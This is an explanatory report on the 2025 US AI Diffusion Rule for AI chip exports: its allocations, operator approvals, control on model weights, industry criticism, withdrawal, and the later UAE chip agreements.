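BIS would review license applications under a presumption of approval until a country reached its allocation, and under a policy of denial after that. Every country would have the same allocation, so India could receive no more chips under license than Luxembourg. Chips that arrived before 2025 would not count against the allocation, and chips that broke down or left the country would stop counting.

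Because BIS set the limit in TPP, more powerful chips used it up faster. A country could buy about 25,000 chips with twice the H100's TPP. An applicant had to submit a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve a share of the allocation without a real sale. The licence generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS planned to publish running totals so companies could see how much of each allocation was left.

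A government could double its country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, agreements with these assurances would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

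The rule was unclear about American companies that wanted to build data centres in a middle-group country with an ordinary licence. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any company headquartered in the United States or a partner country, but another applied the allocation to anything shipped to a middle-group country. In its published answers to questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security followed the second paragraph and counted all licensed chips against the host country's allocation unless their owner had the special approval for data centre operators.

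### Approved data centre operators

BIS had introduced that approval in October 2024, with a rule in the Federal Register (2024). It already had a "validated end user" scheme, which let trusted companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The 2024 rule extended the scheme to data centres in countries where AI chips needed a licence, except those in group D:5. An applicant normally had to list its current and potential customers, describe its security and its dealings with companies under US sanctions, and agree to inspections by US officials. Its government had to give assurances about safe use. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State jointly assessed each application.

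The Diffusion Rule split the scheme into two types of approval, national and universal, and added limits on quantity. In both cases the owner of the chips had to apply, and any separate company that operated them needed its own approval. Chips belonging to approved companies did not count against the country allocation.

National approval was open to companies from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group and covered one country at a time. Each company had its own cap in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027:

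| Period | Cap per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
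| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each approved company's cap applied to all the chips in the rule's strictest category that it had installed in the country, not to its new purchases each quarter. BIS had estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set the caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own cap, so the country as a whole had no overall limit.

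An applicant for national approval also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a nearby secure server and back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the chip is close to the server.

BIS was inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. In the section on applications, it wrote that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government first. But in the guidelines for approved operators, it made companies from the middle group eligible only if the two governments had an arrangement.

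Universal approval was for companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country. A single approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group, as long as they told BIS about each new site 180 days before any chips went there. Their limits were shares of the AI computing power that the whole corporate group owned:

- no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners
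- no more than 7% in any single middle-group country
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could thus have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 in the middle group altogether. It would have had to use at least four countries in the group to reach the 25% limit. The limits would have risen with the company's total number of chips. The White House thought 7% would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, which assumes a company with several million.

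### Conditions on approved data centres

Approved companies had to follow 19 guidelines, many aimed at keeping out Chinese ownership, equipment and staff. An operator could have no ties, including joint research, to the armed forces and intelligence services that US rules restrict. It had to report Chinese shareholders and lenders, but if it was listed on a stock exchange in a partner country, it could leave out very small investments. It also had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A company with Huawei's Ascend chips in its data centres would therefore have had to stop relying on them before it could get Nvidia chips under this route.

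Data centres had to meet the security controls associated with FedRAMP High, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to detect tampering, prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and track them in transit and on disposal.

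People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country could not have unescorted access. Former employees of companies from those countries needed extra vetting. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the rules on staff and the main security standards.

Every six months, an operator had to give BIS a full site-by-site account of its own AI chips and those of its parent and subsidiary companies. BIS could audit the operator's records and facilities, and could withdraw its approval if the operator broke the conditions. The operator could not transfer chips to anyone based in an arms-embargoed country, and it was responsible for preventing the use of its chips in censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

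Under the guidelines, an approved company also needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the rule's size threshold at a site in a middle-group country, or to rent out chips anywhere for a middle-group company to train one. Without permission, it could still run finished models for customers and train smaller ones. It could also fine-tune a model above the threshold (train it further for a particular purpose) if the extra training was no more than 25% of the original.

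### The control on unpublished model weights

The threshold came from the rule's other new control, which covered model weights. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. They are easier to steal than a rack of servers because a thief can send them anywhere over a network. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as a refusal to help with weapons.

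BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them. That is over 300 times the computing used to train GPT-3. The rule included a method for counting operations. For each item of training data, a simple network performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to correct its parameters, so the total is

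operations = 6 × parameters × items of training data

By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. That training would take 50,000 H100s a little over three weeks at their full rated speed for 16-bit numbers.

A developer could not avoid the threshold by shifting most of the computation to another model. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

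BIS would have reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the partner group. Companies from the United States and partner countries could have stored the weights of their own or each other's models anywhere except in the arms-embargoed countries, if the facility met the main security conditions. An American developer could have run its newest model from a data centre in Malaysia, but would have needed a licence to give a Malaysian company a copy. A new foreign direct product rule would have applied the same limits to models that developers outside the United States trained on controlled chips.

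BIS did not control published weights. It knew of no open model above 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models, including for safety research, outweighed the risks for the moment. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. As open models improved, the effective threshold would therefore rise. A company could also adapt an open model without bringing it under the control, as long as the additional training did not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (In its introduction to the rule, BIS gave the first of these figures as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself has the larger number.)

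The rule placed no new restrictions on using models through an app or a programming interface, which lets a customer send questions to a model without holding the weights. But BIS warned cloud companies in the United States that if they trained a model above the threshold for a customer with a parent company outside the partner group, it would treat this as a sign that the weights might leave the country illegally.

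### Example: a data centre with 100,000 chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in early 2025 a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners wanted to build a data centre with 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP.

| Route | H100s available | Who would own them |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year | The Malaysian company |
| Country allocation | Up to 50,000 until the end of 2027 | The Malaysian company |
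| Doubled country allocation | Up to 100,000 until the end of 2027 | The Malaysian company |
| National approval | 100,000 by late 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | The Malaysian company |
| Universal approval | 7% of the owner's total | An American or partner-country company |

Filling the building through small orders would have taken almost 59 years. With ordinary licences, the company could have built half of the project if no one else in Malaysia had used any of the allocation. The company would not have had to meet the guidelines for approved operators, although BIS could have attached conditions to any licence.

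If the Malaysian government had reached an agreement with Washington, the doubled allocation would have been almost exactly enough for the project, leaving other Malaysian buyers to rely on small orders or get approval themselves. BIS had not set any allocations for years after 2027.

National approval would have allowed the full 100,000 chips from the last quarter of 2025, with room for more, without using any of the country allocation. In return, the company would have had to end any reliance on Huawei's chips and networking equipment, open its records to BIS and accept the limit on training. It might also have needed an agreement between the two governments, depending on which of BIS's statements applied. If the chips had twice the H100's TPP, 100,000 of them would not have fitted under the cap until the third quarter of 2026.

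The Malaysian company could instead have let an American cloud provider with universal approval install and operate the chips. To put 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, the provider would have needed a total of about 1.43 million H100s or their equivalent. A provider with 500,000 could have put only 35,000 there. The Malaysian company could have supplied the land, building and electricity and rented computing power, but it could not have operated the chips itself, because operators also needed universal approval, which was open only to companies from the United States and partner countries.

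Two owners could also have shared the site, with the Malaysian company obtaining a license for 50,000 chips under the country allocation and an American provider installing another 50,000 under its universal approval. The provider would have needed about 714,000 chips worldwide to install that many there.

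## The arguments over the Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Companies began to attack the Diffusion Rule in December 2024, when they had seen only a draft, and the dispute continued until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the following May that it would not enforce the rule. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the rule as a compromise between controlling powerful AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. Critics mostly thought it gave up too much promotion of American products for control, while defenders thought it gave up little because buyers had no good alternative to American chips.

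### The parties and their interests

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, was one of the rule's main defenders outside government. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) explained it as an attempt to use computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. He and the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich also defended the rule in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion.

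The companies that objected all made money from the exports in question. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported two days later that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, and that 17% of its revenue came from China. Oracle and Microsoft rent out computing power. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put the company's spending on AI infrastructure that year at $80 billion, more than half of it in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, also objected. Its members account for 99% of the US industry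 by revenue, according to its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025).

Goodrich advised listeners to watch what these companies told their shareholders. Some had publicly called earlier controls catastrophic, then told shareholders they expected no effect. Heim added that a change of administration gave companies a chance to get rid of the rule, so they had reason to protest loudly regardless of how much the rule would cost them.

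### Diversion

Before the rule, a company with no Chinese parent could import any number of H100s into Malaysia without a US licence. BIS therefore had no list of chips to check, and Goodrich compared its task to finding a needle in a haystack. He cited reports that someone had filled a data centre with chips for a single inspection by Nvidia and then removed them all. A worldwide licence requirement and regular reports from approved operators would have given officials a record to compare with what they found.

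The alternative is to extend the controls to countries as smuggling appears in them, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call whack-a-mole. After BIS extended the controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected controls there to push it to India, Latin America or other parts of Asia. One such move is weak evidence of a pattern, but the reasoning is plausible because a smuggler needs only one country without controls.

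Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, wrote three posts against the rule. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) called the fear of diversion unfounded. He argued that cloud companies watch their chips closely because the chips earn them money, and that a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses too much electricity to hide.

That may well be true of Oracle's own data centres, but it does not address local companies that order servers to resell them. An owner who knows exactly where a chip is may also still be renting it to a Chinese customer. The rule would have done little about such rentals either, as Heim admitted on ChinaTalk. But he thought that approved operators, who would have had a continuing relationship with BIS, could be made to check how customers used their computing power.

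Nvidia claimed that the rule would do nothing for US security and would control technology already common in gaming computers. The second claim was misleading, because the rule required no licence for gaming cards outside the arms-embargoed countries.

### Where the largest clusters would be

Goodrich argued for keeping large data centres at home by pointing to chip manufacturing, where the US share fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and China paid companies to build plants there. He feared that Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with over a trillion dollars to spend, would do the same for AI. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) warned that the places with cheap power and generous incentives might not share US priorities and would be hard to insulate from Beijing.

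The rule's percentage limits would mostly have preserved the existing distribution of American companies' AI computing power. Heim assumed that officials had chosen the limits knowing that these companies already had more than half of their AI computing power in the United States, and more than three-quarters in the United States and partner countries combined. Microsoft expected to keep a "solid majority" of its AI computing power in the United States anyway.

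Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, objected that the rule effectively shrank 143 countries to three and a half, because the 25% limit for the whole middle group divided by the 7% limit for one country is about 3.6. But a company would be restricted to that few countries only if it used the full 7% in each. It could instead have put 1% in each of 25 countries.

He had a better argument against tying the limit to a company's total number of chips. If Oracle installed more chips in the United States to run video games, it could also send more to Malaysia, even though the risk there would be no smaller. A percentage limit makes sense for keeping most of the industry at home, but it is a poor measure of how many chips are safe in a particular country.

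Patel doubted that all the chips kept out of the middle group would go to American sites instead, because the West was short of data centre space. Some sales would be lost. The rule set no cap for partners such as Canada and Norway, and President Biden had signed an order to speed up construction of data centres and power supplies in the United States. But new power plants take years to build, so the shortage would probably have lasted through much of the period the rule covered.

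The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, raised a different problem. The Biden administration had described its controls as a "small yard" with a high fence, meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses, but limits on AI computing power could hold back whole economies. The historian Chris Miller answered that customers abroad could still use American models over the internet. Goodrich thought that Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI than on its own data centres. He also pointed out that the newest US supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons has 44,000 GPUs, fewer than the rule would have allowed each middle-group country to import under licence. Schneider was not fully persuaded. Some observers credited the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's efficiency partly to its team's long experience of running its own servers, which a company that only rents them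 would not get.

### Security conditions as the price of chips

*Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes how BIS could use exemptions from a worldwide restriction to make data centre operators track and report on their chips. In Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule as a way to build a "trusted technology ecosystem" without stifling innovation.

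Heim compared American computing power to the international banking system, which gives countries access on demand but can also cut them off. The comparison explains both why the arrangement appeals to Washington and why a foreign government might pay extra for a supplier outside American control.

Glueck (2024) predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that many countries would find the conditions on approved data centres unacceptable. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favoured hard bargaining, such as asking Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, but thought the rule offered too little in return. A country could double its allocation through an agreement with Washington, but the rule described no way for it to join the favoured partners. A government with little hope of joining them has less reason to make expensive reforms.

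Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) later objected that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smaller models have become more useful for specific tasks, and countries also compete on how quickly their businesses adopt AI. If so, the threat to withhold chips matters less to a government that mainly wants AI in its hospitals and banks, though it still matters to one such as the UAE's, which wants to host very large data centres.

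### Would the caps push buyers to China?

The companies' main argument was that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap left by national quotas, and Glueck (2024) made it at length. He wrote that Huawei had won much of Africa's telecoms market with subsidised equipment, and that China could now do the same with AI. Chinese chips were slower, he argued, but customers could compensate by using more of them. He proposed that American companies "flood the zone" before Chinese ones arrived. In January 2025 he claimed that the rule would shrink the global market for US chip firms by 80%.

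Microsoft emphasised the uncertainty the rule created for customers in the middle group, who need to know that they can buy more computing power in later years. Smith called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and argued that doubt about future supply would make customers look elsewhere. If he was right, US companies could lose sales even in a country nowhere near its cap.

Glueck did not show how he arrived at 80%, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the rule. Buyers in the United States and the 18 partner countries had no quota, and if Heim was right, most of the world's AI computing power was already in those 19 countries.

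On ChinaTalk, Goodrich answered the larger argument with evidence about supply. He said China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced processors and was years behind in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Its chipmakers were struggling to fill orders from Baidu and Tencent at home. Nobody had found a data centre outside China with Chinese chips equivalent to even 10,000 H100s. Heim had looked through a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of which had hardware information, and found two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910. That count may miss Chinese developers who do not disclose their hardware, but it suggests that developers rarely chose these chips at the time.

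A buyer would also have had to rewrite its software for Huawei's tools, and Goodrich doubted that a Thai company would have the skills. He expected buyers who disliked the licensing process to choose Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the rule did not cover and that runs trained models well. In that case Nvidia would have lost some revenue but kept the customer.

Mario's Law does not fix the problem with Glueck's argument. If Chinese chips are slower, a buyer needs more of them to match an American cluster, and China could not make enough. His later appeal to DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared in January 2025, has a similar weakness. A country can run a Chinese model on American chips, so the model's popularity does not show that Chinese hardware can replace Nvidia's.

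Glueck's stronger claim, made in February, was that the quotas would send so much money and demand to Chinese chipmakers that Beijing would no longer need to subsidise them. Evidence of a shortage in 2025 cannot disprove this prediction. But Chinese companies already had more orders than they could fill, so extra orders from abroad would not have helped them much until they could get better manufacturing equipment. Goodrich accepted that everything depended on the separate US controls on that equipment.

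Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's weakness would last, and he wanted intelligence agencies to keep checking that assumption. Goodrich said the limits would need review if China could make millions of comparable chips. Goodrich also warned against reading too much into a few exports, because Beijing could tell Chinese companies to use more H20s and could send Huawei chips to prominent foreign projects to make the American policy look like a failure.

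### Allies in the middle group

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and asked for unlimited access to advanced chips. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records complaints from members of the Parliament that the rule divided EU countries into tiers and so threatened the single market. European researchers worried about the rule's effect on plans to train models on the EU's supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

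India and Israel also protested at their exclusion from the favoured group, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report. Glueck mocked the classification for putting Israel in the same group as Yemen. Smith visited Warsaw in February 2025 to announce a $700 million data centre expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and wrote afterwards that leaders of countries like Poland were asking why they were in the second tier. Poland and Switzerland had both been on the list of 20 partners in the draft that Glueck described in December 2024, but BIS removed them before publication without a public explanation.

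The rule would have done most of these countries little practical harm at first. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that most data centres have far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so the standard allocation would have covered much commercial use. The exception was India, which they expected to reach its cap quickly.

That reply does not address the European complaint, which was about the ranking itself and the barrier it created within the EU's single market. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep a system of country groups, but they too thought that the excluded European countries posed little smuggling risk and that offending them would do serious diplomatic harm. This objection did the most damage to the rule as written, and it was also the one BIS could have resolved most easily, by adding the excluded countries to the list.

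### An advantage for the largest cloud companies

Several speakers on ChinaTalk thought the rule would help the companies complaining about it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had lawyers, compliance staff and experience with the FedRAMP High security standard. Heim pointed out that Microsoft had needed a separate licence for each shipment to the UAE, whereas universal approval would let it build in many countries. A small cloud company in Nepal would have found national approval much harder to get. Schneider said a country like Brunei might have had to rent from Amazon instead of building its own system with Nvidia.

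He therefore found it odd that the large cloud companies did not support the rule. Goodrich replied that no industry welcomes a regulator, and recalled carmakers' resistance to seat belts. The companies' interests also differed. Nvidia sells chips and does better with many independent buyers. Goodrich thought that Oracle, which builds chips into systems for customers, would suffer about as much as the chipmakers.

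Glueck denied that Oracle wanted protection. He argued that a standard for sensitive US government data made no sense for ordinary commercial data centres and would change the cost of building them everywhere. He also noted that one FedRAMP High control requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction, which, read literally, would have excluded nearly every foreign site. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since it created the approval for foreign data centres, but applicants would have needed clarification before spending any money.

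The rule favored American companies, even if BIS did not intend it to, because stricter security conditions leave fewer companies able to meet them, and those companies would mostly have been American. Supporters could regard this as useful, since a few large American operators are easier to supervise, but it also gave governments that wanted their own cloud industry a reason to look for another supplier.

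### Limits fixed in 2025

Glueck predicted that better chips would soon make the caps outdated. But BIS had set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), so a country that bought better chips would have been allowed fewer of them, with the same total computing power.

The growth of the largest clusters mattered more. Heim mentioned that Elon Musk had recently announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s, twice the standard allocation for a country. If, for example, the largest cluster quadrupled in size every year, it would have the computing power of 1.6 million H100s after two years, and the same allocation would fall from half of the largest cluster to about 3% of it.

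The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly wanted this result, since it aimed to keep the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries. Only the caps for approved companies would have risen over time. In its published answers to questions, BIS said that a three-year plan gave companies predictability. It set no allocations for later years because security needs, world politics and the industry were all changing. A company planning a data centre to last ten years would have had certainty for only three of them.

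Heim accepted that any fixed threshold would need constant revision, because ordinary computers might one day exceed it. He also worried that the rule was too loose on chips for running models. These chips were becoming more important because newer models gave better answers when they had more time to compute each one, yet anyone could buy one such chip, the H20, without limit. He wanted future controls to include it.

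### The complaint about consultation

Nvidia said in its statement that the rule was "drafted in secret", and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed it out days before a change of president, without meaningful input from industry. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, noted the lack of a formal process for outside comments. It had joined four other associations in a letter of concern the month before.

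The rule was late, but officials had prepared for it. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, refers to a policy process involving other parts of the US government. Goodrich recalled that BIS had asked industry in October 2023 for ideas on preventing diversion, including controls built into the chips, and had received a lukewarm response. The 2018 export control statute exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal first.

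Companies could comment after the rule was published, and Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 May 2025, the day they had to start complying. By then, the official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security rule showed 67 comments. Comments at that stage can lead to amendments, but companies must prepare for the existing text in the meantime. Earlier consultation might have exposed the FedRAMP problem and the contradictions in the licensing provisions. The published rule did include one change that companies wanted, giving them 120 days to comply instead of the 60 in the draft that Glueck read in early January.

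### Objections to any worldwide control, and milder designs

Some critics would have opposed any version of the rule. Nvidia wanted to return to the policies of the first Trump administration. In a comment to BIS, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need their models to spread worldwide because users everywhere generate data that helps improve the models. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also addressed sales to China itself. It accepted a ban on sales of advanced AI technology to China's military but opposed cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market.

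Glueck opposed a worldwide licence requirement, but he would have kept the restrictions on China and added controls on the training of frontier models and on the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. He asked BIS to withdraw the rule and publish a proposal for consultation, and thought a 90-day delay would do no harm. His plan would have spared hospitals and banks, but officials would have needed to find out what customers were doing with their chips, which is difficult without the records he wanted to avoid.

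Microsoft's position was closer to that of BIS. The company wanted to keep the security standards and the restrictions on use by adversaries, give the Commerce Department more resources, and drop the quantity caps and the second tier for friendly countries. This would have preserved much of the protection against diversion but abandoned the aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries.

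Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed the most detailed revision:

- The favoured group would include the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland, and other countries could earn a place in it.
- India would get a larger allocation.
- Cloud companies with universal approval would keep their overall limits but lose the 7% limit for each country.
- The limit on small orders without a licence would fall from 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, then double annually for three years.

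The last change would have tightened the rule. They feared that a buyer could set up several shell organisations and collect large numbers of chips without a licence. Glueck, by contrast, had dismissed the draft's exception for small orders as too small to be useful. The limit would have reached 2,400 after three doublings, so the difference was mainly in the early years. But removing the 7% limit would have let an American company put its whole 25% share for the middle group in a single country such as the UAE.

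CNAS (2025) also recommended revising the rule. It urged officials to protect the American lead in computing power and better enforce the rules against smuggling, while still allowing AI to spread.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was starting to rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS would publish a formal notice in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later, and that its officials would not enforce the new requirements in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. None of these reasons depended on whether buyers were about to switch to Huawei.

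An instruction to officials does not repeal a regulation, and in mid-2026 Compliance Podcast Network's *AI Diffusion Confusion* was still discussing whether the rescission had actually happened. The 2023 controls continued to apply, so Saudi and Emirati buyers still needed licences and most Malaysian buyers did not. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists advanced chips, equipment containing them and some high-bandwidth memory among the items still controlled.

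BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day, covering Huawei's chips, the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and warning signs of diversion. The Japanese company TIMEWELL recounts that BIS at first warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. China called this "unilateral economic bullying" and threatened legal consequences for companies that followed the guidance. BIS later dropped the words "anywhere in the world" but kept the guidance. So in the same week that it abandoned the caps on American chips, the US government tried to discourage other countries from buying the main alternative.

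BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no direct evidence of its effects, such as whether the caps would have sent Indian or Emirati buyers to Huawei or whether the licence requirement would have reduced smuggling. Nvidia said in January 2025 that the rule was already harming US interests, and Smith reported in February that customers were worried. Both statements were about expectations in the months before the rule was due to apply, and both came from companies that wanted it changed.

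The administration promised "much simpler" guidance in place of the country groups and showed interest in deals with individual governments, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The law firm thought such deals could help the industry grow but might fragment the controls and make diversion to China easier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned a few days before the announcement that Washington lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of these deals. The Biden administration had taken months to help arrange one agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had failed to reach a broader one with the UAE's government.

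## Supplying on conditions: the Gulf agreements and the American AI Exports Program

After withdrawing the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with one government at a time, starting in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar could afford very large data centres, and the 2023 controls still required a licence for AI chips going there, so Washington could ask for something in return for licences. It lacked this leverage over most countries. BIS had exempted Israel from the 2023 requirement, for example, so Nvidia's partners need no agreement between governments to use its processors there. They plan to use more than 200,000 of them in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

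### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, was founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In 2020 G42 worked on COVID-19 testing with the Chinese genomics company BGI and ran trials of a vaccine made by China's state-owned Sinopharm. It also used Huawei equipment, and one of its funds held shares in ByteDance.

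In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials feared G42 could pass US technology to China. Two months later Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military.

By then G42 was already changing suppliers. In August 2023 the US government had told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its best chips to some Middle Eastern countries, and BIS extended the requirement that autumn. In December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

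Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud and, according to the New York Times, to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies also gave both governments security assurances in a binding agreement.

G42's financial separation from China was less complete than its technical one. Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over the fund that held G42's Chinese investments. Tahnoon chairs both G42 and Lunate, so he still oversaw those investments.

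### The agreement of May 2025

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a plan for a five-gigawatt data centre campus there. They did not announce a number of chips, but Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

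The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. G42 also wants to sell computing to other countries. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* describes Peng Xiao's hope that AI services will become an Emirati export.

The UAE had already promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In the May agreement, it committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and to prevent diversion.

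The investment condition delayed the chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licences under the agreement only after the UAE settled its plans for matching investments, and that these licences covered American companies' projects but not G42.

Matching investment relates to the Diffusion Rule's aim of keeping most large clusters in the United States and partner countries, but it does not stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from serving a Chinese customer. If the UAE finances an equal amount of new capacity in the United States, the agreement does not shift the balance of capacity abroad. But American data centres had plenty of investors in 2025, so some of the Emirati money may have paid for data centres that would have been built anyway.

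### Licences for named companies

Microsoft was the first to bring large numbers of advanced chips into the UAE. It said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, the model before the H100. It also said that new licences in September allowed the equivalent of another 60,400.

G42 got approval later that month. The approval covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Humain in Saudi Arabia was approved for the same number, according to *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an article by iFynx, a software company that works in the Gulf. The Commerce Department made both approvals subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 runs its American chips under an internal compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment.

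In July 2026 BIS replaced much of this licensing with a list of approved recipients. The new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE out of group D:4 and into A:5, the list of close partners. On its own, that would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips going to most Emirati buyers. BIS kept the requirement but exempted:

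- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and all end users are on the list. For those companies, the rule does not limit the number of chips. It also has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's detailed security standards for data centres or its limit on training the most advanced closed models in middle-group countries. The American companies and the UAE government also gained easier access to other controlled goods, including some military items, but G42 and Core42 did not.

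Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy also took part in decisions under the 2024 scheme for approved data centres. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, writes that officials had argued over licences for companies like G42, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that the new rule leaves no room for that debate.

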